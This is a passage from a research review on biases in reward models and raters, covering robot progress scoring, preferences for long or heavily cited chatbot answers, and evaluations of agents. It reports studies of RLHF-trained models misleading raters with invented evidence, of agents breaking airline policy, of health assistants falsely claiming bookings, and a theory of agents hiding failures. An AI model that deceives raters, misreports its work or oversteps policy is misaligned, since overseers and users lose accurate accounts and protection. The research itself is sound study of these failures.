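*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained models to grade a whole attempt from 1 to 5 based on the state at the end of the video. A 5 means the final state satisfies all the requirements, and a 1 means nothing relevant to the goal has changed.

This avoids labelling every frame by elapsed time, but most faults in execution still don't lower the grade. A robot that bumps a bowl and then puts the lid down correctly can get a 5, unless the bowl is visibly out of place. The researchers gave every successful demonstration a 5 and converted RoboArena's progress scores to the same scale. They created examples with lower grades by cutting demonstrations short or pairing a video with a different instruction. For example, they labelled a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot as partial progress towards putting the pepper on a shelf.

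One practical reason to use progress was faster learning. In simulations of three tasks, Lee and colleagues found that policies learned much faster with rewards from models trained to predict progress than with rewards from a model trained to predict success or failure. With the progress rewards, policies learned almost as fast as with the simulator's own success signal.

They also trained a real robot arm with rewards from their model, a person, or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics. The person gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The table shows the success rates after training, with 20 trials for each reward source.

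| Source of reward | Moving a toy onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward clearly improved the policies. It fell short of the person by five successes on one task and two on the other, which could be due to chance. The experiment measured only success, so it doesn't show whether the robots trained on progress scores handled the toy or the drawer less carefully.

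*TrustRoboReward*, whose AI rater grades progress on the same scale, adds direct comparisons between videos. In 20.15% of the training pairs, the rater chose the video it graded lower. Wang and colleagues kept the comparisons and changed the grades as little as possible to remove these contradictions. If the rater gave video A a 4 and video B a 2 but chose B, both grades become 3.

The resulting model's comparisons agreed with people's ratings better than its grades did, with rank correlations of 0.55 for comparisons and 0.42 for grades. This supports giving priority to comparisons, but it doesn't show that they capture more about execution quality. If the AI rater gave too much weight to progress when comparing videos, changing the grades to match would give them the same bias.

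The test of the model as a training signal is also indirect, because no robot carried out the tasks. Wang and colleagues used the model to improve a system that generates a video of a robot task from a starting image. Three people judged 68 pairs of results by majority vote, and the new model beat RoboReward in about 69% of them.

### Adding comparisons to time labels

Liang and colleagues trained Robometer to predict the fraction of time elapsed (t/T) at each frame of a successful demonstration, whether the robot had finished, and which of two videos better completed the task. The comparisons let them use failed attempts, which had no frame-by-frame progress labels. They collected no new human preferences. Instead, they automatically ranked demonstrations above failed attempts, videos that match the instruction above those that don't, and normal videos above partly reversed ones.

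Where recordings have progress scores, as in RoboArena, Robometer treats the one with the higher score as preferred. This discards some of the evaluators' judgments, because their preferences didn't always agree with their scores. If an evaluator preferred a careful robot with a lower score, Robometer's rule would reverse that preference. If the evaluator gave both robots the same score but preferred the tidier one, the rule would give no preference.

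Comparisons still strongly affected how the model ranked attempts. Liang and colleagues tested versions of Robometer on new recordings of failed, imperfect and successful attempts. In the table, a ranking score of 1 means every pair is in the right order, and 0 means as many pairs are wrong as right.

| Training data | Value-order correlation | Ranking of attempts | Average reward gap between success and failure |
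|---|---|---|---|
| Time labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Time labels and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Both, with failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The ranking score doubled while the value-order correlation hardly changed. A developer who looked only at the correlation would have seen no reason to add comparisons or failed attempts.

The full model also helped train real robots. On one task, training with Robometer raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a task with two stages, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Liang and colleagues report that the robot learned to avoid some of its earlier errors, including collisions. They don't give a count, and the robot may have learned to avoid only those collisions that made it fail.

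During training, Robometer could easily miss brief faults because it reduces each video to eight frames. In a 28-second video, the frames are four seconds apart, so a one-second bump has about a one-in-four chance of appearing in one. Later frames would show evidence of the bump only if it left a visible trace, such as a toppled bowl. Liang and colleagues also note that the model has no direct information about contact force and isn't trained to predict dangerous states. They suggest adding a separate safety output trained on safety labels.

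### Marking where progress is lost

Nie and colleagues tried to correct the time labels more directly. They used GPT-5.6 Sol and human annotators to mark where progress stalled, reversed, or recovered in about 100,000 robot recordings. The annotators only had to judge relative progress, for example that a robot was further from finishing just after dropping a cup than just before, without having to say how complete the task was at each moment.

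Successful recordings without such events keep their time labels. For a robot that drops something and recovers, training adds the penalty

max(0, p − min(p_before, p_after) + m)²

Here p is the model's progress score just after the drop, p_before is its score before the drop, p_after is its score after the recovery, and m is a margin. If p_before is 0.6, p_after is 0.55 and m is 0.1, then a p of 0.65 gets a penalty of (0.65 − 0.55 + 0.1)² = 0.04, while any p up to 0.45 gets none.

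Nie and colleagues compared this method with adding preferences between whole videos. They trained policies on four simulated tasks. The success rate, averaged over the course of training, was 19.6% with time labels alone, 19.4% with preferences added, and 36.7% with the marked events added. They say the preferences didn't help because the policy's reward depends on changes from moment to moment, and a preference for one video over another doesn't indicate when progress was lost.

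This need not conflict with the benefit that Liang and colleagues found from comparisons, because a model can improve at ranking whole attempts without improving at tracking changes within an attempt. The marked events were not enough by themselves either. A model trained further on them without time labels produced scores that varied by only about 0.002 within a video, too little to guide a policy.

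The larger test used 40 simulated tasks in four groups. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded after training with each model's progress reward plus a reward for completing the task.

| Progress reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 47 | 66 | 27 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 37 | 58 | 64 | 32 |
| Robometer | 34 | 61 | 56 | 41 |
| Event2Reward | 47 | 72 | 76 | 55 |

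Event2Reward did best in every group. In two of the groups, Robometer's rewards led to lower success than using no progress reward, so a progress model can make a policy worse. On real robots, after 30 minutes of training, Event2Reward averaged 60% success on three insertion tasks, such as plugging in a cable, compared with 38% for Robometer. On three easier tasks, Event2Reward averaged 90% and Robometer 82%.

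Nie and colleagues use the progress score in a form of reward shaping that Ng and colleagues identified, in which errors in the score can in principle slow learning but can't change which behaviour is best. The task's own reward depends only on completion, so careful handling still gets no extra reward.

The annotations can also miss faults in execution, because annotators marked stalls and losses of progress, and a robot can damage something without either. If a lid strikes a bowl but continues smoothly to the table, annotators may find no event to mark. The recording would then keep its ordinary time labels, which continue to increase during the collision.

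## Chatbot answers that look correct and complete

A video shows how close a robot has come to its goal, but a written answer gives only indirect signs of how much of the task the chatbot has done. An answer looks complete if it is long, addresses every part of the question, cites many sources and ends with a confident conclusion. These can all be merits, since an answer that covers more is often more useful and references let a reader check it. But a chatbot can produce them without doing the work, by padding the text or citing pages that don't support its claims.

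Chatbots can also win approval by agreeing with the user, which is a separate bias called sycophancy. Suppose the borrower in the loan example already believes that early repayment would save $2,000. The borrower might approve of a one-line reply because it confirms that figure, or of a three-part answer with different figures because it looks thorough.

### Raters with a few minutes to check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human-style feedback makes a language model's mistakes harder to spot. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

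In the reading task, the model saw a question about a passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it on their own test cases. The researchers knew which answers and programs were correct because several people had answered the reading questions without a time limit and each programming problem came with an average of 34 tests.

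Thirty-five people rated the reading answers and ten students rated the programs. For each task, they judged the model's outputs on 250 questions, from before and after training, without knowing which version had produced each output.

The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models. One learned from human judgements of arguments on the same kind of task, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model. They had noticed that raters usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

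| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved of the trained models' outputs more often, although the outputs were hardly more accurate. The false-positive rate, shown in the last column, rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last. This measure includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in accuracy can't explain the rise. In the first row, raters did worse than chance after training.

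The raters used the full three minutes on reading answers from both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on the trained version's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become lazier. But the model's arguments for wrong answers had changed. Before training, they were often self-contradictory or relied on irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. One argument included made-up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and a rater cited them as a reason to agree.

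The trained model's programs were also more tangled, so raters relied more on their own tests. One of these programs passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it was clearly laid out, and raters could easily find its mistake.

The programming result matches apparent progress more closely than the reading result, because a program that passes every test the rater thinks of looks finished. In the reading task, both versions of the model gave one answer and one argument, so the trained version looked more convincing but no further along.

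The raters accepted wrong answers because they couldn't tell the answers were wrong, much as people rating robots can miss a brief collision. They weren't knowingly choosing a good appearance over a correct answer. Raters on the reading task earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one, so accepting a wrong answer cost them money.

### What the re-examination found

In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICLR listed a challenge to this work, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll. They had set out to build on the original code, and found faults in the training setup that the original paper hadn't mentioned.

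In the reading task, the training program cut each passage off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, so the model couldn't have worked out the answer to most questions. The reward models scored each argument without seeing any of the passage. They couldn't penalise an invented quotation, so the model could raise its score only by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

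The programming task had a milder version of the fault. The training program cut problem descriptions off after 384 tokens, which truncated about 30% of them, and limited the model's programs to the same length.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then reran one experiment, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model. With the original setup, the reward again rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to a language model that could read longer texts, and had it write its argument before its answer. With these changes, accuracy rose along with the reward, from below 50% to about 70%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at about 50%.

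A further run used the new language model and the new order of argument and answer, but again left out the text that had originally been missing. Accuracy was much lower than with the full passage, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the low accuracy, but the older model or the way it answered must also have contributed to the original decline in accuracy as the reward rose.

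The re-examiners did not repeat the part with human raters or rerun the other two experiments. They say they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of the programming result. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' reactions. But they object that the study can't show how strong the incentive is in ordinary training.

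The original researchers replied that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitated people who have no time to check a long article. This fairly describes many raters, but not those behind the task-specific reward model, who had no time limit and had other help in checking the arguments.

The measurements of human raters are still valid. When raters had three minutes and saw a persuasive argument for a wrong answer, they accepted the answer about two times in three. But the reading experiments no longer support the claim that a standard training setup produces such arguments, or produces them this often. The programming result is better supported, though its reward came from a rule that passing two easy tests was enough. It shows what happens when a developer rewards programs for passing the checks that a hurried person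 would make. A reward model fitted to real raters might be stricter or more lenient.

### References as a sign of thorough work

Raters who can't check an answer may judge it by how well researched it looks. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators scored answers from four chatbots, and two analysts then reviewed the scores. All five belonged to the research team. The three rounds used 10, 7 and 6 prompts, so each evaluator judged 92 answers.

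The analysts found that evaluators treated dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. One evaluator complained that an answer was too brief, although the analysts thought it clear and complete. When the team asked about a UNESCO charter that doesn't exist, Gemini correctly said so but then speculated about related changes, and no evaluator objected.

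The study included only three colleagues, so it suggests a pattern without establishing how common it is. The evaluators were also inconsistent and sometimes gave low scores to accurate answers with credible sources. The team did not vary the number of references while keeping the rest of an answer the same, so an evaluator who liked an answer with many references may have liked something else about it.

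*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected a much larger sample, about 12,000 votes from members of the public who put their own questions to two anonymous chatbots with web search. Adding differences in length and number of citations to the Bradley–Terry model gave coefficients of 0.334 for length and 0.209 for citations. If two answers were otherwise equal, a lead of one unit on the analysis's normalised scale would give an answer a 58% chance of winning if the lead were in length, and a 55% chance if it were in citations.

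The preference for length was less than half as strong when users wanted a single fact (0.156). This suggests users weren't rewarding length for its own sake, because extra text is less likely to help someone who only wants a date or a name.

The researchers also checked whether citations supported the claims attached to them. For about 800 conversations, a language model compared each claim with the cited web page and labelled the page as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. Users favoured answers with more irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) almost as strongly as answers with more supporting ones (0.29). Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

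An irrelevant citation makes an answer look better researched without making it more reliable, so this result is the closest the chatbot data come to separating apparent progress from quality. But Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis shows only correlations. A longer answer has room for more claims, and so for more citations of both kinds. Some of the pages counted as irrelevant covered a related topic or supported a slightly different claim, and a user might reasonably have found them useful.

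Researchers judging scientific answers showed the opposite preference. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, in which 102 researchers judged answers to scientific questions. The analysis controlled for several features at once, including length and unique content, meaning content that the rival answer lacked. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. The same increase in diversity, which is higher when an answer draws evenly on many sources, raised it by 1.8 points. Unique content raised it by 4.2 points.

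A smaller dataset of 169 expert comparisons showed the same pattern for citations. The experts also marked answers down when in-text citations didn't match the reference list, so at least some of them looked closely at the references.

These results don't necessarily contradict the public votes. Hou and colleagues measure the number of citations separately from their diversity. An answer that cites ten different papers once each has both more citations and more diverse ones than an answer that cites three papers once each. The negative effect they found is for additional citations at the same level of diversity, such as repeated references to the same few papers. The experts may also have been better than the public at recognising padding. Without the same analysis of both datasets, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to who judged the answers.

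### Longer answers

Length is easier to measure than completeness, and datasets differ widely in how strongly it correlates with being preferred. In the human comparisons behind *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of AI judges, annotators preferred the longer answer about 70% of the time. In the data for *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. Averages can hide large differences within individual pairs, but a general preference for longer answers as strong as the one in the first dataset would normally produce a larger gap in average length.

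In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), 106 people rated answers that they either read or heard. Longer answers got higher ratings in both groups, though the effect was stronger for text (p = 0.045). The effect among listeners suggests that the look of a full page is not the only reason people rate longer answers higher.

AI judges may favor longer answers more than people do. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of comparisons between long answers, includes a test in which GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice 419 times. In 248 of those cases, GPT-4o picked the longer answer and people picked the more concise one. Replacing human raters with an AI judge could therefore add a preference for length that the raters didn't have.

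The medical comparisons in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) come closer to showing a conflict between preference and quality. The preferred answers were systematically longer, and they tended to score lower on the criteria that matter most for safety. These findings are worrying, but they don't show that length led people to choose unsafe answers. Longer answers might have won because of their explanations, and unsafe ones for a different reason, such as being less cautious.

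To find out whether length affects the choice, researchers have to vary the length. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with practising lawyers in *JudgmentBench*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three levels of quality by asking for excellent, good or intermediate work on six criteria, such as precision and completeness. The better document was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs that lawyers compared, so a lawyer who always chose the longer document would have seemed to judge quality almost perfectly.

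Twelve of the lawyers returned to judge new versions of pairs they had seen before. The excellent document stayed the same, but the model rewrote the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one by as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the rewrite had to be about 1,400 words.

Across 300 judgements, the excellent document's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part L that goes with being longer and a part Q that goes with everything else. If the rewriting reversed L and left Q alone, then

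50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7

which gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points. About two thirds of the excellent documents' advantage therefore went with length. The fall in their share of wins is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 11 to 41 points, because only twelve people took part.

In the original comparisons, the size of the difference in length hardly mattered. Lawyers chose the better document 64.0% of the time when the difference was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. They may have responded to which document was longer without paying much attention to how much longer it was.

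This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because the researchers changed the length themselves, but it doesn't prove that the lawyers were wrong. A model told to write another 800 words may repeat itself, but it may also discuss more clauses and exceptions, which a client would want. The researchers say they can't separate a bias towards length from a preference for useful analysis. The labels aren't an independent standard of quality either, because they record what the model was told to write rather than what it wrote.

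### When a complete-looking answer deserves to win

Raters can prefer complete answers because they overlook errors, as they do with robot faults, even if they give coverage the right weight. In the loan example, one answer gives all three figures but gets them wrong, while the other gives two correct figures and admits that the third is missing. Suppose raters give coverage and accuracy a weight of 2 each, as the task owner intends. The first answer leads by 1/3 in coverage and trails by 1 in accuracy, so raters who check the figures choose it 21% of the time. Raters who can't check, and assume that both answers are equally accurate, choose it 66% of the time.

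Wen and colleagues' raters seem to have been in the second group, because they wanted the correct answer and had a financial reason to find it. Giving such people more time or better tools should help more than telling them that accuracy matters.

Public votes could more plausibly reflect a real difference in values. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's website for comparing chatbots, warns that some users may not read both answers before voting. It adds that a liking for long or confident answers is hard to distinguish from a genuine preference. Users of such sites also choose their own criteria, so they can vote for the longer answer without breaking any rule.

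An annotator's error is easier to identify when the project has stated its priorities. Annotators for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) compared long research reports and had to put relevance to the question first, then usefulness, then completeness. Their instructions warned that a longer report, or one with more citations, isn't automatically better. By the project's own standard, an annotator would show progress bias by choosing the more complete of two equally relevant reports when the other was more useful.

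*Judging the Judges* (2026) used two sets of answer pairs to test whether five AI models could tell padding from real completeness. In one set, the longer answer is a padded version of the shorter one, so a good judge should call a tie or prefer the shorter. In the other, the shorter answer is a cut-off version of the longer one, so a good judge should prefer the longer. Three of the five models favoured padding, but they also chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Claude leaned slightly against padding and still chose the complete answer 96% of the time. If human raters judged as Claude did, their preference for longer answers in ordinary data would be a response to content rather than a bias.

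## Coding, data-analysis and service agents that appear to have finished

Users can read a chatbot's whole answer, but an AI agent does most of its work before it writes anything for the user. An agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to run code, edit files or change records. If an agent loses a third of the rows while merging two spreadsheets, its final report can still have clear charts and a confident conclusion. The evidence of the mistake is in a long log of commands, which the user may never open.

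People who rate agents tend to judge a long piece of work by its last and most presentable part. As a result, they easily notice apparent progress but have trouble judging how well the work was executed, even when they care about both.

### Votes on complete data analyses

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,038 votes from 779 people over four months. Users uploaded their own data and asked for an analysis. Each user picked one model, the website picked another, and both analysed the same data. The website showed the two results in random order and hid the models' names until the user had voted. The average analysis took 12 minutes and 28.5 tool calls, and the average PDF report was 13 pages long.

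In 1,751 of the votes, users also ticked one or more reasons from a list. They ticked "More complete" in 60.9% of these votes, "More accurate" in 48.5%, "Better charts" in 31.8% and "Faster" in 11.1%.

Completeness and quality sometimes overlap. In a task about health spending, the winning analysis got credit for adding separate models for each country and comparing their errors. In one about house prices, the winning analysis included a test of its predictions on held-out data. A careful analyst would also take these steps, so a voter who rewards them is rewarding good work as well as broad coverage.

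Sun and colleagues then compared the votes with measured features of the analyses. For each feature, the table shows how often the analysis with more of it won. It also shows the chance of winning, under their full statistical model, for an analysis that leads by one unit in that feature alone. A unit is one standard deviation of the differences between paired analyses, on a logarithmic scale. The statistical model also accounts for which two language models were being compared.

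| Feature | Analysis with more of it won | Chance of winning with a one-unit lead |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 69.3% | 61% |
| Tables | 68.7% | 61% |
| Words | 68.3% | 45% (not significant) |
| Generated files | 67.2% | 55% |
| Tool calls | 64.1% | 52% (not significant) |
| Figures | 57.2% | 63% |
| Pages | 50.4% | 42% (not significant) |

Longer reports usually won, but word count had no clear effect once the model controlled for the other features. Figures, tables and running time still predicted votes. These users don't seem to have rewarded length for its own sake, though some chatbot raters may have.

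A figure can show a real finding or just fill a page, and the counts don't distinguish between the two. Similarly, an agent may run longer because it is checking its results or because it keeps making mistakes. The statistical model accounts for differences in overall quality between language models, but not between individual analyses. If the analyses with more tables also tended to be more accurate, users who cared only about accuracy would produce the same pattern.

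DSArena has no independent measure of which analyses were correct, so it can't establish whether there is a progress bias. The closest evidence is its rankings based on the reasons users ticked for their votes. Claude Opus 5 ranked first overall and among votes for completeness and for charts, but GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first among votes for accuracy. Those accuracy votes record only which analysis users thought was more accurate.

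### How model judges voted on the same analyses

Sun and colleagues also had three language models judge 500 of the pairs. Each model's verdicts matched the human votes about two thirds of the time, compared with half for random guessing. Their written explanations emphasized validation, consistent numbers and statistical support for the conclusions.

The researchers conclude that people put more weight on visual presentation than the judges do. In the 500 sampled pairs, people chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, 13 percentage points more often than the judges did. But people's choices in this sample differed from their choices in the full set of votes.

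| Analysis with | People, all votes | People, sampled pairs | Average of the judges, sampled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More figures | 57.2% | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| More pages | 50.4% | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| More tool calls | 64.1% | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| More generated files | 67.2% | 64.9% | 71.7% |
| Shorter running time | 30.7% | 37.4% | 31.1% |

A random sample of 500 votes would rarely differ from the full set by more than about five points, but the result for pages differs by more than 18. The paper gives no explanation, but the sample may not have been typical, or the researchers may have counted pages and figures differently. Across all the votes, people chose the report with more figures about as often as the judges did in the sample, so the 13-point gap is weak evidence of a general difference between people and models.

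A more direct comparison of appearance and quality uses the 37 sampled pairs in which all three judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. The judges chose the more correct report between 68% and 78% of the time. People chose it in 15 of the 37 pairs (40.5%).

One of these differences came from an analysis of survival times, where some subjects leave a study before anyone knows their outcome. The judges preferred the report that accounted for these subjects and did not treat a non-significant difference as proof that two groups were the same. The human user preferred the other report, which had stronger charts.

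A bias towards polished work could produce this result, but 15 out of 37 is also compatible with people choosing the more correct report half the time. The judges also decided which report was more correct, so naturally they sided with it more often than people did. A statistician who checked the 37 pairs without seeing the votes could settle whether the judges were right. Even if they were, the users may have missed the error, because someone who uploads data for an AI agent to analyse may not know how to handle subjects who leave a study early.

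### Letting raters run the program

Raters can often find faults in a computer program by using it. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a voting website that runs code from two anonymous models and shows both results at the same time. Users can click through a web page, play a game, or edit the code and run it again. In one example, two models wrote code for a photo gallery, and both versions looked reasonable as text, but only one produced a working gallery when run.

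The website collected more than 14,000 conversations in five months. Zhuo and colleagues based their ranking on 4,731 votes from conversations with at least two exchanges in which the code had run. They also tested AI judges on these conversations, and most judges matched the human votes better when given the results of running the code.

That improvement suggests the votes depended partly on how the programs behaved, which the judges couldn't easily work out from the text. It doesn't show how much running the code changed people's minds, because the ranking left out votes on code that hadn't run. A fairer test would show the same pairs to two groups and let only one group run the programs.

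Running a program also doesn't guarantee that raters will prefer the version that works. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of a Sudoku website. The human rater preferred the one with a polished page, whose game crashed when a player entered it, over a sparse-looking one whose game worked.

The Sudoku pair is a single, unusual case. WebCraftBench uses an AI agent to explore each website as a software tester would, and then AI judges score its appearance, its usability and how well it meets the user's requirements. The scores agreed with human preferences on 85.3% of 197 pairs. Among the 50 pairs with the largest gaps in score, the Sudoku pair was the only disagreement. If people regularly preferred attractive websites that didn't work, there should have been more such cases, although appearance also accounts for a third of the score.

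The rater may have seen the crash and forgiven it, or may never have started the game. Additional annotators had reviewed and corrected all the votes, which makes a careless click less likely, but they too could have judged by the opening page. Liu and colleagues point out that the vote alone doesn't show how the rater weighed appearance against reliability.

A rater who looks only at a website's opening page would often misjudge how usable the site is. Across the websites in the main test, appearance and usability scores had a correlation of only 0.36, and some plain sites worked better than some attractive ones.

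### Service agents that should have refused

An agent that changes records can also go wrong by doing what the customer asks. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The airline's policy doesn't allow it, so the agent should refuse, but it cancels the reservation and the conversation ends politely.

The task was to handle the request according to the policy, so a polite refusal would have completed it. The agent that cancels appears to have got further than one that refuses, because it has carried out the request. Im calls the cancellation a premature commitment, an error in which the agent changes the database when the policy does not allow it.

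The study used τ²-bench, a test in which agents talk to simulated customers of an airline or a shop. Im ran 2,160 conversations, and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, graded each transcript as a pass or a fail. Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations for three things: whether the agent handled the request correctly, followed the policy, and was right to change the database or leave it alone.

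The people were much stricter than the model. Im estimates that in 58.4% of conversations, they agreed on whether the agent had handled the request correctly. In 39.9%, the model passed the agent and the people failed it, and the reverse happened in only 1.8%. Since the people failed the agent in about 43% of conversations, the model must have passed it in roughly nine in ten of those.

The people also confirmed 11 premature commitments in their sample, and the model passed all 11. Im then gave several models the full transcripts of the sampled conversations, because the first test had shortened the long ones. The table shows the results for the weakest and strongest models, and for a simple rule that checks whether the agent changed the database when it should have.

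| Evaluator | Premature commitments passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |

GPT-4.1-mini did no better when it had the policy, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. With the policy, the stronger model caught every premature commitment, but it also failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled perfectly. The simple rule has an advantage because it uses the benchmark's answer key to determine whether each task calls for a change. It would also catch all 11 cases by definition, since Im counted only unexpected changes as premature commitments.

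The model judge seems to have responded more to smooth, polite transcripts than to progress. It passed some conversations in which the agent did too little, which a bias towards finished work would not explain. In one, a faulty safety check blocked a legitimate change to an order, and the customer never got the change.

The two annotators had the policy, the whole conversation, and a list of every attempted database change and its result. Their guidelines told them to check what the policy allowed, then whether its conditions had been met, and then what the agent had done. A user who votes after reading only the agent's last message has none of this information or guidance, so the results also don't show that people in general rate agents strictly.

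Even with it, the two annotators, Im and a colleague, initially disagreed on at least one label in 62 of the 120 conversations. They had the most trouble deciding whether the agent had followed the policy. They settled their disagreements together, but the main results held when Im used only the labels on which they had agreed independently. Those labels included 10 of the premature commitments, all of which the model had passed.

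### Requests completed without the necessary care

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) measured task completion separately from the care that should come before it. Ten language models acted as health assistants for simulated patients in 1,200 scenarios and could book appointments, request prescription refills and send messages to doctors.

Two of the ten models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also judged every conversation, scoring it from 1 to 5 on six criteria, with 3 as a pass. The assistants passed on task completion in 93% to 100% of conversations, but on triage in 32% to 88%. Triage means finding out how serious a problem is and directing the patient to the right level of care. Many assistants handled what sounded like an administrative request without asking about the patient's symptoms.

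Suppose a patient with chest pain asks for an appointment next week. One assistant books it straight away, exactly as the patient asked. Another books nothing, but asks about the pain and sends the patient to the emergency department, which may save the patient's life.

The weakest assistant, built on Qwen3-Next-80B, also frequently reported that it had booked an appointment or submitted a refill when it had not used any tool. The simulated patients could not tell because they saw only the assistant's replies, but the scoring models could see the record of tool use. The strongest assistants never made these false reports, and one weaker assistant, built on GPT-OSS-120B, rarely did.

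To check the scores, eight clinicians rated a sample of 75 conversations. Depending on the criterion, the models' scores were within one point of the clinicians' average in 79% to 93% of cases. This is a loose standard on a five-point scale, but small scoring errors can't explain the large gap between completion and triage. No one in the study chose between two assistants, so it doesn't show that patients would prefer the one that books at once. But agents often completed a request without taking enough care, so people who rate agents will often face this choice.

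### Deceptive inflation

If raters can't see failures, training can teach an agent to hide them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. In its theory, raters prefer the attempt they believe is more valuable, but they base this belief on partial observations.

Let J_obs(π) be the average value that raters assign to the work of a policy π, based on what they can see. Let Ē⁺(π) be the average amount by which they overestimate it, counting an attempt as zero if they value it correctly or too low. The policy π exhibits deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy π_ref if

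Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref)

In words, raters overestimate the policy's work by more than they overestimate the reference policy's, and they also think the work is better.

Suppose an agent has to merge two customer lists and count the customers. The merge works in eight cases out of ten. A correct count is worth 1 to the client, a reported failure is worth 0, and a wrong count is worth −1 because the client will rely on it. One policy reports every failed merge, while another gives a count anyway and doesn't mention the failure. The rater sees only the final report and assumes the count is correct if the report mentions no failure.

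| Policy | True average value | Average value according to the rater | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports failures | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Hides failures | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Hiding failures makes the agent less useful, but the rater values its work more, so training on the rater's judgements will favour hiding failures. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive.

The incentive to hide failures remains even when the rater is more suspicious. If the rater assumes that one clean report in ten conceals a failure, a clean report is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to them. An admitted failure is worth 0, so a policy that reports its failures and gives a clean report on 80% of tasks averages 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A policy that hides its failures averages 0.8. Hiding failures scores higher as long as the rater thinks a clean report is more likely to be right than wrong.

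Like someone who overlooks a robot's collision, the rater in this example has no progress bias but votes as if they preferred a finished report to an honest one. Here, though, the agent's own behaviour determines what the rater can see.

This kind of training can lead to deceptive inflation, as when an agent hides failures, and also to overjustification, in which an agent gives up some real value to keep raters from underestimating its work. For instance, it might spend time on charts that show how thorough it has been when another check of the data would have been more useful. Lang and colleagues proved that if no policy is both truly optimal and optimal according to the raters, then any policy that is optimal according to the raters must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any truly optimal policy.

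The preference for figures in DSArena could reflect either problem or neither. Extra charts might distract users from errors, draw attention to work that was already sound, or help users understand the results. The theory describes what can go wrong but not how often it does, and measuring that would require knowing the true value of each analysis.

### Obstacles that agents leave out

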